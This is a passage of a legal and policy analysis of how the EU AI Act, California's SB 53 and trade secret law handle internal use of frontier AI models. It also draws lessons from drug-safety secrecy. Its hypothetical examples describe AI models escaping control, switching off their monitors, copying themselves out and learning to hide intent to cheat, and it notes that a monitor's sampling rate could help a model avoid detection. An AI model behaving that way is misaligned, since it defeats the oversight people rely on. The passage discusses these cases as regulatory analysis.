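The analogy is imperfect because some scientific projects are enormous, as Pistillo concedes with the example of the Large Hadron Collider. EU data protection law also describes scientific research broadly, including technological development and privately funded work, and a developer would certainly cite that description. Even so, it would be hard to show that a general-purpose model meets the "sole purpose" test if staff also use it for ordinary coding.

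Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company places a model on the market or puts it into service. The exemption covers training and early testing but ends once employees start relying on the model. OpenAI could invoke it for the research model in the Hugging Face breach if its staff were only testing the model, but the argument would be weaker if they also used it for everyday work.

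| Situation | Do the duties for models apply? |
|---|---|
| The company uses the model internally, then sells it in Europe | Yes, and some duties begin before release |
| The company never sells it, but staff in Europe use it to build a commercial product | Probably |
| The company never sells it and uses it only outside Europe to build a product sold there | Probably not, but disputed |
| The company builds and uses it only for scientific research | No |
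| The company is still training or testing it and plans no release | Probably not |

### The duties for models with systemic risk

The extra duties apply to general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The duties apply regardless of the developer's revenue.

The developer's first duty, under Article 52, is to notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will meet it. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes this as a duty to give notice when a company knows it is developing such a model. Companies plan their computing budgets before training starts, so the Commission may learn of a model before it exists. The Commission must publish a list of these models,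 subject to protecting trade secrets.

The company must keep up-to-date **technical documentation** on the model's design, training, testing and evaluation results, but has to provide it to the AI Office only on request.

Article 55 requires the company to assess and reduce systemic risks from the model's development as well as from its sale and use, including by testing the model as an attacker would. This matters for internal use because a company that will eventually sell a model in Europe cannot ignore the risks it poses before the sale.

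**Serious incidents** must be reported to the AI Office "without undue delay". The Act's definition covers death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. If an escaped model destroyed $900 million of property, the incident would be reportable under the Act but not under California's property-damage test, which has a billion-dollar threshold. Most near misses would still go unreported.

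A company must provide adequate cybersecurity for both the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. A model's weights are worth stealing whether or not the company sells access to it, so this duty suits internal models well.

### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties briefly, and the 2025 Code of Practice supplies the detail. The Code's safety and security chapter calls for each signatory to write a framework for managing systemic risk, much like the one California requires. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, and must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of finishing it. California's law gives the state no express right to an unredacted framework.

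The most important document is the Model Report, which goes to the AI Office by the time the company releases the model in Europe. A company acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it first sends an interim version. The report must explain:

- how the model behaves and how people use it, including inside the company;
- why the company considers the remaining risk acceptable;
- the results of its risk assessments and evaluations, and the safeguards it has chosen;
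- what independent evaluators found, if they took part.

This comes much closer to the underlying assessment than California's summary does.

The EU duties are weak on timing. Kwon and Casper point out that the Model Report is due when a model reaches the market, and that the main document covering internal systems is the high-level framework. In the earlier example, a developer trains a model in January and releases it in October after months of internal use. The AI Office would probably know about the model by January, before Cal OES, but it would not receive the Model Report until October, when Cal OES would already have three summaries. If the company canceled the release, the AI Office might never receive a Model Report.

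The Code covers the months in between, but most of the work it requires is recorded only in the company's own files. Signatories must assess risk throughout a model's life and run lighter evaluations at trigger points they set themselves, such as a given amount of training or a new set of permissions. They may continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risk acceptable. They must also consider whether the model can automate AI research.

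Some of this information reaches the AI Office later. A Model Report must describe the versions of the model that the company uses itself as well as those it sells, and how their safeguards differ, so it should cover an in-house version with fewer filters. It must also outline the company's development plans for the following six months and mention any other AI models the company will use to help carry them out. A report on a commercial product could therefore reveal that the company is using an unreleased model to help build its successor.

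After release, the company must update the report when the risk changes materially, and at least every six months for its most capable models on the market, with some exceptions. Kwon and Casper object that the company decides what counts as material. If engineers adjust an internal system every week, the company might never feel obliged to write a new report.

### Incident deadlines and the public summary

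The Code replaces "without undue delay" with fixed deadlines, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights, a model copying itself out, or a cyberattack | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

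The company must then send updates at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. California requires only the first report.

Under these deadlines, OpenAI's first report on the Hugging Face breach would have been due by July 25, five days after the company connected its agents to the attack. One of the two models, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already a commercial product. If OpenAI sold it in Europe, the company could not have relied on the argument about unreleased models. It might instead have argued that the breach caused none of the harms in the Act's definition, which does not mention cyberattacks. The Code's wording is clearer and better suited to this kind of event. There appears to be no public record of whether OpenAI filed a report.

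The public gets much less information. Signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as is necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and each company initially decides what is necessary. They may also remove sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken their safeguards. California's transparency report is more dependable because a large developer must publish one with each new frontier model. Neither regime guarantees the public any information about a model that stays in-house.

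### Who signed

Signing the Code of Practice is voluntary, but the Act applies to non-signatories too. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that matters for internal use, and Meta signed none of the code.

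Meta must still assess systemic risks and report serious incidents, but it has to show the Commission another adequate way of complying. It has not committed to sending Model Reports or meeting the five-day deadline. The AI Office can request the same information from Meta, but it has to know what to request.

### Secrecy under Article 78

Articles 53(7) and 55(3) apply the Act's general confidentiality rule, Article 78, to documents that the Commission obtains from model providers. In the text published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the rule binds the Commission, national authorities and anyone else involved in applying the Act, which would include an outside expert hired to test a model. They must protect intellectual property, confidential business information and trade secrets, including source code, subject to exceptions in EU trade secret law.

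Article 78 also requires authorities to request only strictly necessary data, secure it, and delete it once they no longer need it. Deletion reduces the damage from a leak but could make it harder to check a company's new claims against its old ones.

Under paragraph 4, in the copy published by DATUREX, the authorities keep their rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings despite the confidentiality rules. Paragraph 5 allows exchanges with regulators outside the EU under confidentiality agreements. SB 53 has no comparable provision for warnings based on internal-use summaries.

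The European rule is also less absolute than California's exemption from public-records requests. Article 78 protects certain kinds of information but does not make every Model Report permanently secret. Anyone in the EU can request Commission documents under a separate law, Regulation 1049/2001. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. Most requests for a Model Report would probably fail, since EU courts have let the Commission presume that some investigation files are confidential. But a requester could at least argue that the public interest outweighs the harm and ask for the parts that are safe to release, neither of which is open to someone requesting a summary from Cal OES.

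### What the AI Office can demand

The Commission acts through its AI Office, which has three main powers over model providers:

1. **Requesting information (Article 91).** The AI Office can ask for the documents that the Act requires, and for anything else it needs to assess compliance. The power extends to the full risk assessment, which Cal OES has no express right to see.
2. **Evaluating the model (Article 92).** If the documents are insufficient, or if it is investigating a systemic risk, the Office can test the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can request technical access, including to source code.
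3. **Requiring changes (Article 93).** The Office can ask a provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The Commission can also fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for giving misleading answers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that evaluations can take place before release. If no release is planned, the provider could respond to a request by arguing that the Act does not cover the model, and the Commission would have to settle whether it does before insisting on compliance.

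The third power fits internal use least well, because recalling a model from the market achieves nothing if the company never sold it. An order to reduce a serious risk would be more useful and could perhaps require stronger monitoring or narrower permissions, but Article 93 does not expressly mention stopping internal use.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained enforcement powers. According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about their Article 55 duties. The Office also opened a channel for whistleblowers, who may be its best source of information about models that outsiders cannot see.

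In its requests, the Office asked how companies prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release, according to Unless' *Model access is a supply chain* (2026), a software vendor's blog post. The question about theft is relevant to internal models, but none of the reported questions covers what employees do with unreleased ones. The post also reports that the Office did not name the recipients and skipped some providers it was already in close dialogue with.

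The Commission says it prefers "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves formal powers for cases where these are not enough. Much of what the AI Office learns about internal use may therefore come from private conversations. These can be quicker and franker than formal requests, but outsiders cannot judge whether the Office is asking hard questions.

Staffing also limits how much the Office can check. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 staff in July, with 38 on the AI safety team and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has proposed hiring 38 more people. Pour Demain, a think tank, recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

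For models that reached the European market before August 2, 2025, companies have until August 2, 2027, to comply fully with the rules.

### What the July 2026 amendments changed

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act shortly before enforcement began. It delayed many rules for high-risk AI systems but left the model duties, Article 78 and the AI Office's powers over models unchanged. It also kept the wording on market placement and the research exclusions, so the legislature left unresolved whether the Act covers internal use.

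Under the regulation, the Commission can no longer approve the Code through a binding legal act and instead publishes an assessment of whether it is adequate. The regulation also confirms that signing a code does not create a presumption that a company complies with the law.

The AI Office now has sole responsibility for most AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model, including the developer's own use of them. A company's in-house coding agent fits that description if staff in Europe use it. For these systems, the Office has powers that Cal OES lacks. It can enter business premises in the Union, copy records, question staff, and order a company to keep data or give access to the system.

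But these powers enforce the rules for systems, and few of those rules apply to a coding agent. The heavier requirements cover high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, and they will not start until December 2027 at the earliest. The inspection powers could still help indirectly. The European Union limits the use of inspection findings to the purposes of the AI Act as a whole, so the Office could arguably use findings about an internal model to enforce the duties for models.

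### A model used only in California

Suppose a US company trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and lets only its engineers in California use it. The model writes code and produces training data for a chatbot, which runs on a smaller model that the company sells in Europe.

The Act clearly covers the smaller model, because the company places it on the European market. If the model meets the systemic-risk test and the company has signed the Code, the AI Office will receive a Model Report on it. If the company intends to keep using the large model to improve the smaller one, the report should mention this in its outline of future development. The Office could then ask follow-up questions under Article 91 if it needed the answers to assess whether the smaller model complied.

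It is harder to say whether the Act covers the large model. The company could not easily call that model's work purely internal, because the model helps make a product for customers. But even without that exemption, the Act applies only if the company has placed the model on the Union market or put a system containing it into service for its own use "in the Union", and here all the use takes place in California.

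The Commission could argue that an essential part of a European product comes from this model. It could also cite Article 2(1)(c), which covers foreign providers and users of AI systems if the system's output "is used in the Union". Code that runs in a European customer's chatbot might qualify as output. Pistillo applies this clause to a case with a closer connection to the Union, in which a company shares a foreign system's research results with its own staff in Europe. Because the clause covers systems, it would not clearly trigger the duties for models even if it applied.

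Under the current text, the company probably has no duty to notify the Commission about the large model, assess it under Article 55 or send a Model Report on it. That could change if engineers in a Dublin office started using the model for the same work. The company would then be putting a system into service for its own use in the Union, and recital 97 would probably bring the model under the Act. If even one European customer had paid access, the model would clearly be covered.

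California's law would already apply to the large model if the company met the revenue threshold, so Cal OES would receive summaries of any risk assessments. The AI Office can demand the full assessment for the models it covers, but probably not for this one.

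## Whether findings of catastrophic risk can be trade secrets

The laws in California, New York, Illinois and the EU all let companies keep trade secrets out of the documents they publish. California's SB 53 does not define the term, so a court would probably turn to the state's general trade secret statute. Whether a finding of catastrophic risk counts as a trade secret affects what a developer may black out of a published transparency report, whether the developer can sue an employee who reveals the finding, and whether the state would owe compensation if it later published it. It does not affect whether the public can obtain the internal-use summaries through records requests, because SB 53 exempts those summaries whatever they contain.

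### The legal test

California enacted its version of the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that nearly every US state has adopted, in 1984. Congress added a federal claim with the Defend Trade Secrets Act in 2016, and the EU adopted Directive 2016/943 the same year. The three definitions are close:

| Element | California | US federal law | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | Any information, including methods and techniques | Financial, business, scientific, technical, economic or engineering information | Any information |
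| Secrecy | Not generally known to the public or to others who could profit from it | Not generally known to, or readily ascertainable by, others who could profit from it | Not generally known or readily accessible to people who normally deal with such information |
| Value | Independent economic value, actual or potential, from being secret | Same | Commercial value because it is secret |
| Protection | Reasonable efforts to keep it secret | Reasonable measures | Reasonable steps by whoever lawfully controls it |

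Almost anything counts as information in trade secret law. *New AI Transparency Rules Have a Trade Secrets Problem* (Hattingh, 2025) lists research ideas, system prompts, business strategies and knowledge of what does not work. A finding that a model evaded monitoring is also information.

A developer should also be able to show easily that it reasonably protected an internal risk assessment, if it limits access and binds staff and outside testers to confidentiality. Filing a summary with Cal OES does not forfeit the secret, because Cal OES has a duty to protect it. The US Supreme Court explained in *Ruckelshaus v Monsanto*, a 1984 case about pesticide data, that an owner loses a trade secret by disclosing it to people who have no such duty. A developer that describes the same behavior in a public report loses the secret for at least the details it published.

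Most of the dispute is over the remaining requirement, economic value. The information must be worth something because others lack it, and a fact can be secret and damaging without meeting that requirement.

### Finding, method and design

One paragraph of a risk assessment can mix several kinds of information:

- **The finding** is what happened. For example, the model evaded monitoring during a test.
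- **The method** is how the developer discovered it, such as a new way of tempting the model to misbehave.
- **The design details** are facts about the model or its safeguards that come out along the way, such as which stage of training produced the behavior.

Methods and design details are much easier to protect as trade secrets than findings. Hattingh (2026) explains in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* that companies can more easily claim secrecy for "nuts and bolts" information, such as a recipe, because competitors can copy it directly. A general statement such as "the model evaded monitoring" reveals less, and a rival cannot build a better model or monitor from it alone.

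A developer cannot always disclose safety information without revealing a trade secret. Hattingh (2025) imagines a very efficient safety test that a competitor could reconstruct from its basic premise alone, so the developer could lawfully redact the whole procedure. A finding might likewise reveal its method if only one kind of test could have produced it.

Musser (2026), in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause*, adds that AI is unusually easy to reverse-engineer from limited disclosures, because a competitor can train a cheaper model to imitate another model's answers. This is a good reason to control access to a model, but it hardly applies to a written finding. Imitation requires many of the model's outputs, and a risk summary contains few or none.

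### What a rival could learn from a finding

One argument for protecting findings of catastrophic risk as trade secrets is that competitors can benefit from knowing what failed. If a developer spends three months and a great deal of computing power on a safeguard that turns out not to work, a competitor that learns this can skip the experiment. The official commentary on the Uniform Trade Secrets Act expressly includes such negative results, giving the example of long and expensive research proving that a process will not work. Many findings in a risk assessment are of this kind, because they record safeguards that failed.

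Knowing what a developer's models can do can also help rivals. Hattingh argues that the fact that a developer has achieved a capability could itself be a trade secret, if revealing it would undermine the company's competitive edge. If a competitor hears that a model can do a week of research unaided, it learns that the goal is reachable and may move staff and computing power toward it. The US statutes require only potential value, so the developer need not show that anyone has profited yet.

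AI companies also have few ways besides trade secrecy to protect their work. Musser points out that model weights come from a mathematical process and lack the human authorship that copyright requires, and that patents do not cover abstract ideas. Most progress comes from better data, more computing power and accumulated know-how, which only trade secret law protects, so these companies will claim secrecy broadly.

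Much of the harm a developer fears from publication is unrelated to competitors copying its work. For example, some customers will leave if they learn that a model tried to escape its developer's control. The Supreme Court addressed this kind of loss in a footnote to *Monsanto*. If published data reveals a product's harmful side effects and sales fall, the Court reasoned, the loss comes from customers valuing the product less, and it "cannot constitute the taking of a trade secret". The footnote interprets the Constitution and doesn't bind a court reading California's statute, but its reasoning applies well there because the statute also requires a trade secret's value to come from secrecy.

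In the United States, a developer could answer this reply in two ways. It could argue that rivals would profit by quoting the finding in their sales pitches, but they would win customers only because the product looked dangerous, and the footnote excludes that kind of loss. It could also argue that the statutes refer to anyone who could gain economic value from disclosure, which, read literally, includes an investor betting against the company's shares. A court would be unlikely to accept that reading, because it would make nearly every embarrassing fact about a listed company a trade secret.

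The argument that these findings are trade secrets is somewhat stronger in Europe. A recital to the EU directive suggests that information has commercial value if disclosing it would harm its holder's "business or financial interests". Losing customers could count as such harm. However, the directive's definition still requires the value to come from secrecy, and the recital refers to a legitimate interest in confidentiality, which a company would struggle to claim when hiding a catastrophic risk.

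A bare finding of danger is therefore usually not a trade secret, while a capability level or a failed safeguard often can be.

### Six sentences from a summary

Suppose a developer's autumn summary to Cal OES contains these six invented sentences about one unreleased model:

| Sentence | Trade secret? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. "We completed our latest assessment of internal-use risk on September 12." | No | Competitors gain nothing from the date |
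| 2. "In 4 of 200 trials, the model switched off the monitor recording its actions." | Probably not | It reveals a danger, but not how to build or fix anything |
| 3. "The model can complete a week of our AI research without human help." | Probably, while it stays secret | It tells competitors what is achievable and how far behind they are |
| 4. "Retraining on 40,000 examples of honest reporting did not stop this and made its code worse." | Probably | It saves competitors an expensive failure |
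| 5. "Planting fake passwords in old staff chats exposes the behavior at a tenth of the usual cost." | Probably, unless others already do it | Competitors could copy the method and save money |
| 6. "The monitor checks one action in twenty." | Doubtful | Competitors can easily choose their own rate |

The public would most want to read sentence 2. The developer's best argument for secrecy is that competitors could learn from the 2 percent rate how well its safeguards work. But they could do little with that number without knowing how the monitor or the test was built.

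Sentence 4 could be split. The developer could disclose "Our first attempt to fix this failed", which is what the public needs to know, and keep the number of examples and the side effect secret. The trade secret claim would also fail if somebody had already published the result. For instance, OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that penalizing a model for writing down its intention to cheat taught it to hide the intention, so no company can now claim that general lesson as a trade secret.

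Sentence 6 is a weak trade secret, but it should stay confidential because an employee or a model could use it to avoid detection. In a published document, a developer could redact it on security grounds without stretching the definition of a trade secret.

Sentence 3 is the hardest case because it may well be a trade secret and it also describes the risk. A model that can do a week of research unsupervised could do a lot of damage in that week. A vaguer version, such as "the model can do some research unaided", would protect the developer but leave out how long the model can work alone. The trade secret claim would weaken once the developer released the model and customers could see the ability.

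### Exempting a document or a sentence

SB 53 exempts the whole document from disclosure. If Cal OES instead decided sentence by sentence, it could publish sentences 1 and 2 and the short version of sentence 4. Readers would then learn that the company had assessed the model, that the model sometimes switched off its monitor, and that one fix had failed.

California's ordinary rule is closer to the sentence-by-sentence approach. Under the Public Records Act, an agency must normally release the parts of a record that it can reasonably separate from the exempt parts. The Legislature took a similar approach to redactions in the documents that developers publish under SB 53.

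A whole-document exemption has advantages. Agency staff may not know which details would help a competitor, and they cannot take back a sentence once they publish it. Individually harmless sentences might reveal a secret when read together, and the EU definition protects information that is secret only in combination. A developer that expected line-by-line release might also write a vaguer summary, so the state would learn less.

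The loss of candor is harder to prevent than the first two problems, which are manageable because very few companies file summaries and the developer could do the initial sorting. The developer could mark the sentences it wanted to withhold and give a reason for each, and the state could challenge the weak reasons. Without a challenge process, companies would tend to mark anything arguably secret. Hattingh (2025) notes that federal rules on hazardous chemicals and several states' fracking rules already let the government contest such claims, and the federal chemical rules also let members of the public petition for a challenge.

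### When publication is a taking

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. *Monsanto* established that a trade secret can be such property, but that publishing one is not always a taking. Whether it was depended largely on what the government had promised when the company submitted its data.

Monsanto had submitted health, safety and environmental data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in order to register its pesticides. Congress changed the confidentiality rules twice, which divided the data into three periods:

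- **Before October 22, 1972**, the pesticide law was silent on disclosure. Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, so publishing this data would not be a taking.
- **From then until September 30, 1978**, the law promised to protect data that the company had designated as trade secrets. Breaking the promise could be a taking.
- **After September 30, 1978**, the law openly allowed the EPA to publish most safety data. A company that submitted data knowing this could not complain when the agency did so.

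The Court found "no constitutional infirmity" in the provisions and left Monsanto to seek compensation for data from the middle period. A state that takes a trade secret for public use may therefore have to pay for it, but does not necessarily lose its disclosure law. Hattingh's 2025 article incorrectly describes the Court as striking down part of the law.

The 1978 pesticide law also shows how a statute can separate findings from designs. It made the objectives, methods, results and significance of safety tests available to the public, while generally protecting manufacturing processes and the identity of certain added ingredients. A similar rule would release sentence 5 as a test method, even though it may be a trade secret.

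Requiring developers to send confidential summaries to Cal OES is very unlikely to be a taking, because the information stays secret. Publishing summaries already filed is more likely to be one. Developers submitted them under a statute that promised confidentiality, so the summaries resemble Monsanto's data from the middle period. The state could still publish sentences that are not trade secrets, such as sentence 2, without owing compensation under the Takings Clause. For future summaries, the legislature could change the rule before they are filed, which would weaken any expectation of secrecy. Until it does, the state will keep collecting summaries under the existing promise.

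A change in advance might not settle the matter. The Court in *Monsanto* treated the company as having voluntarily submitted its data in exchange for permission to sell pesticides, whereas SB 53 offers developers no license in return for a summary. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), a case about raisins, the Court refused to treat selling produce as a special benefit that the government could make conditional on giving up property. It distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about the hazards of dangerous products. California would argue that a frontier model is also a dangerous product, and for catastrophic risk that seems right.

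Courts also disagree about which test to apply. Musser describes *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, in which a federal appeals court in 2002 invalidated a Massachusetts law on disclosing tobacco ingredients. One judge in the majority thought publication destroyed the entire property right. The other reached the same result by weighing the economic damage, the company's expectations and the character of the government's action. Musser calls the decision the only one to invalidate an entire statute on this ground. He recommends that lawmakers avoid promising secrecy and create a way for companies to claim compensation. For the summaries, SB 53 promises secrecy and creates no way to claim compensation.

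### Federal records after Argus Leader

A finding that is not a trade secret may still be exempt from disclosure if a federal agency holds it, because the Freedom of Information Act separately protects commercial or financial information that is "privileged or confidential". For decades most courts required proof that release would cause substantial competitive harm, which would have made it hard to withhold sentence 2.

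The Supreme Court rejected that requirement in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much money individual stores received from the food stamp program. The Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. It left open whether the assurance is always necessary.

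All six sentences would probably meet that standard if the developer sent them to a federal agency that promised confidentiality. A requester could still argue that sentence 2 is not commercial information. In a 2023 case about suppliers of execution drugs, a federal appeals court in Washington held that information is not commercial merely because its release would have commercial consequences. That holding helps a requester who wants a safety finding, but the developer would answer that a test of its main product is commercial by nature.

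*Argus Leader* therefore makes the precise definition of a trade secret, including the narrower one courts use for drug data, less important for federal records. Agencies must still release the parts of a record they can reasonably separate from the exempt material. The decision does not govern California's records, but it matters for anything developers send to federal officials under this year's voluntary arrangements.

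### xAI's challenge to California

The first major test of these arguments against an AI disclosure law is xAI's challenge to California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013), which requires developers of publicly available generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data. The summary must cover 12 topics, including the data's sources, its size and whether it contains personal information. The law has no exception for trade secrets. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, and published a limited summary the next day. It argues that the law takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and is too vague.

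xAI compares what it would have to reveal to the formula for Coca-Cola, while the law's supporters compare it to an ingredient label, according to Swift (2026), in *xAI challenge to California AI training transparency law has national significance*. Supporters have the better comparison for a high-level summary, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both published theirs.

On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend enforcement while the case continued. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) reports that he accepted that datasets could "hypothetically" be trade secrets but faulted xAI's "generalized, abstract" pleading. According to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026), xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. A developer claiming secrecy for a risk finding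 would face the same difficulty. It would have to explain how a competitor could use sentence 2, and showing that the competitor would learn of the model's misbehavior would not be enough.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, heard xAI's appeal on November 18 and had not published a decision by November 28 (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Judge Bernal has paused the underlying case, but the disclosure duty remains in force. The appeal concerns only whether xAI gets temporary relief, so even a decision in its favor would not finally settle the trade secret question.

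The free speech claim may matter more for safety laws than the trade secret claim. Judge Bernal saw a "distinct possibility" that it would succeed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that a broad free speech ruling could endanger transparency rules in SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law, and that a trade secret ruling probably threatens them less. Those laws already exempt trade secrets from publication.

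Confidential summaries also look less vulnerable to the speech claim than public reports do. Judge Bernal classified AB 2013 as a duty to speak directly to the public, as distinct from a duty to report to the government. A win for xAI could therefore weaken the requirement for public reports but leave the requirement for confidential summaries in place.

### Whistleblowers and the public interest

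The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects people from liability under federal and state trade secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This immunity also covers documents filed in court under seal. Employers must mention the immunity in confidentiality agreements, or they cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from an employee who was not told.

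Suppose an engineer notices that the developer left sentence 2 out of its summary, and confidentially sends the full assessment to California's Attorney General. The omission may violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements, so the immunity should apply even though the assessment contains real trade secrets. The immunity would be less certain if the summary were accurate and the engineer thought the model too dangerous to use, since a danger is not necessarily a violation of law. SB 53's own employee protections would help in some of these cases, because they cover some serious dangers as well as violations.

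Neither law clearly protects an engineer who goes to a journalist. If the engineer revealed only sentence 2, the developer would probably have no trade secret claim, but it could still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement.

European law goes further. The trade secrets directive excuses someone who reveals a secret to expose misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity, if they acted to protect the general public interest. It also leaves in place laws that require companies to disclose trade secrets in the public interest. The EU's separate whistleblower directive, which now covers breaches of the AI Act, can protect people who go to the press if the authorities fail to act or the public faces imminent danger.

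Some American states limit trade secrecy for safety information. Hattingh's 2025 article cites a California statute that excludes certain health and safety data from trade secret protection, and a Pennsylvania rule on storage tanks that can require disclosure even of real trade secrets. The article proposes a similar exception for AI, under which a developer could not use trade secrecy to redact information that the public needs in order to be reasonably informed about catastrophic risk, but could still redact it for security reasons.

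That exception would be most useful for information like that in sentence 3, which may be a real trade secret but is also necessary for understanding the risk. "Reasonably informed" is vague, and the developer would make the first judgment, so the rule would need a state official who can challenge that judgment. The exception would improve the published frameworks and transparency reports, but it would not make the internal-use summaries public.

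## What drug regulation shows about secret safety data

Drug companies have sent confidential safety data to governments for decades, so researchers have had time to measure what the secrecy hid. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees far more than Cal OES does. A company that wants to sell a new drug must give the agency its trial results, including the bad ones, and the FDA can refuse to approve the drug. For a long time much of this material stayed in the agency's files, while doctors relied on what the companies chose to publish.

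### What the FDA must keep secret

Federal law forbids anyone to reveal certain information that companies give the FDA. The ban, in section 331(j) of title 21 of the US Code, covers "any method or process which as a trade secret is entitled to protection", according to the text on GovInfo. It allows disclosure to the health department's staff and to the courts. On a natural reading, the ban covers information about how a company makes a drug, but not data on how many patients the drug made ill.

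The FDA used to define trade secrets much more broadly. Its regulations copied the definition in the Restatement of Torts, a summary of American case law. Under that definition, a trade secret could be any compilation of information that gave a business an advantage over competitors, which describes nearly all unpublished safety data.

In *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Food and Drug Administration* (1983), the D.C. Circuit rejected the broad definition of a trade secret for public-records requests. A consumer group had asked for records on lenses that surgeons implant in the eye after removing cataracts, including several thousand reports of adverse reactions. The court ruled that safety reports were not trade secrets. It defined a trade secret as "a secret, commercially valuable plan, formula, process, or device" that a company uses to make its product and that results from innovation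 or substantial effort.

The court rejected the Restatement's broad definition for two main reasons. First, it left almost nothing for the Freedom of Information Act's separate exemption for confidential commercial information to cover. When the judges asked for an example of information that only that exemption would cover, the government's lawyer could not give one. Second, the definition came from disputes with departing employees, in which courts do not have to weigh the public's interest in safety data. The FDA later adopted the narrow wording, which appears in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Trade secrets and commercial or financial information which is privileged or confidential* (2012).

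The consumer group won the argument about the definition but did not get most of the records. The court held that the safety data was commercial information, because manufacturers needed it to win approval, and that most of it was confidential, because releasing it would give rivals expensive research for free. It sent only seven documents back for reconsideration.

The judges did require the harm to come from competitors using the data, not from embarrassment or unhappy customers. The Supreme Court's 2019 decision in *Argus Leader* removed that protection for requesters by dropping the competitive harm test. Varadarajan (2021) argues that the new standard will greatly expand what companies can keep from the public.

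A narrow definition of trade secrets therefore achieves little if another exemption covers the same documents. If California added the 1983 definition to SB 53, developers could redact less of their published reports, but the internal-use summaries would stay secret.

### Antidepressants that looked better in print

*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 12 antidepressants with articles in medical journals. The reviews covered 74 trials and 12,564 patients. For each trial, the researchers looked for a matching article and checked whether it agreed with the FDA's reading of the result.

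| FDA's view of the result | Trials | Published in line with that view | Published as if positive | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | Not applicable | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

A doctor who read every article would have seen 51 trials, of which 48, or 94 percent, appeared to succeed. The success rate in the FDA's files was 51 percent. The published results made the drugs look 32 percent more effective overall than the FDA's data did, and between 11 and 69 percent more effective for individual drugs. The complete data still favored the drugs over placebo.

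*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy of treatments*, which added 31 trials of newer drugs, found that negative trials were presented as positive when articles left out unfavorable outcomes or swapped a trial's main measure for a secondary one. Neither method required companies to invent numbers. A developer's internal-use summary could likewise describe at length the tests a model passed and omit the one it failed.

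FDA secrecy was only part of the cause. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit articles or journals had rejected them. Their study was possible because the FDA releases its staff's reviews of the drugs it approves. Those reviews contain less than the full data, but enough to expose the problem. Cal OES has no duty to review the summaries it receives, so California may have no equivalent document to release.

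The problem is not limited to antidepressants. *Reporting bias in medical research* found examples for 40 medical conditions and around 50 treatments.

### Tamiflu and the full reports

Before the 2009 flu pandemic, the US government stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of the antiviral drug Tamiflu (oseltamivir). The US health department expected the drug to reduce hospital admissions and save lives. *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports* (Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar, 2012) traces most such claims to a single 2003 paper that pooled ten trials by the manufacturer, Roche. European and Australian regulators also accepted that the drug reduced complications.

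The FDA knew about the same trials and disagreed. It required Tamiflu's label to say that the drug had no proven effect on complications, and it cited Roche for claiming otherwise. But it never challenged the more optimistic claims of its own parent, the health department. The government kept buying the drug even though the FDA, the agency with the best information, had reached a sounder conclusion.

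Doshi and colleagues were updating a review for Cochrane, a network of researchers who pool medical evidence. They wanted the clinical study reports, which run to hundreds or thousands of pages per trial and include the original plan, any changes to it and detailed results. In December 2009 Roche publicly promised full reports on the ten trials. It sent about 3,200 pages, and over the next year and a half it gave a series of reasons for withholding the rest. It had earlier offered access under a confidentiality agreement that would have required the researchers to keep the agreement itself secret.

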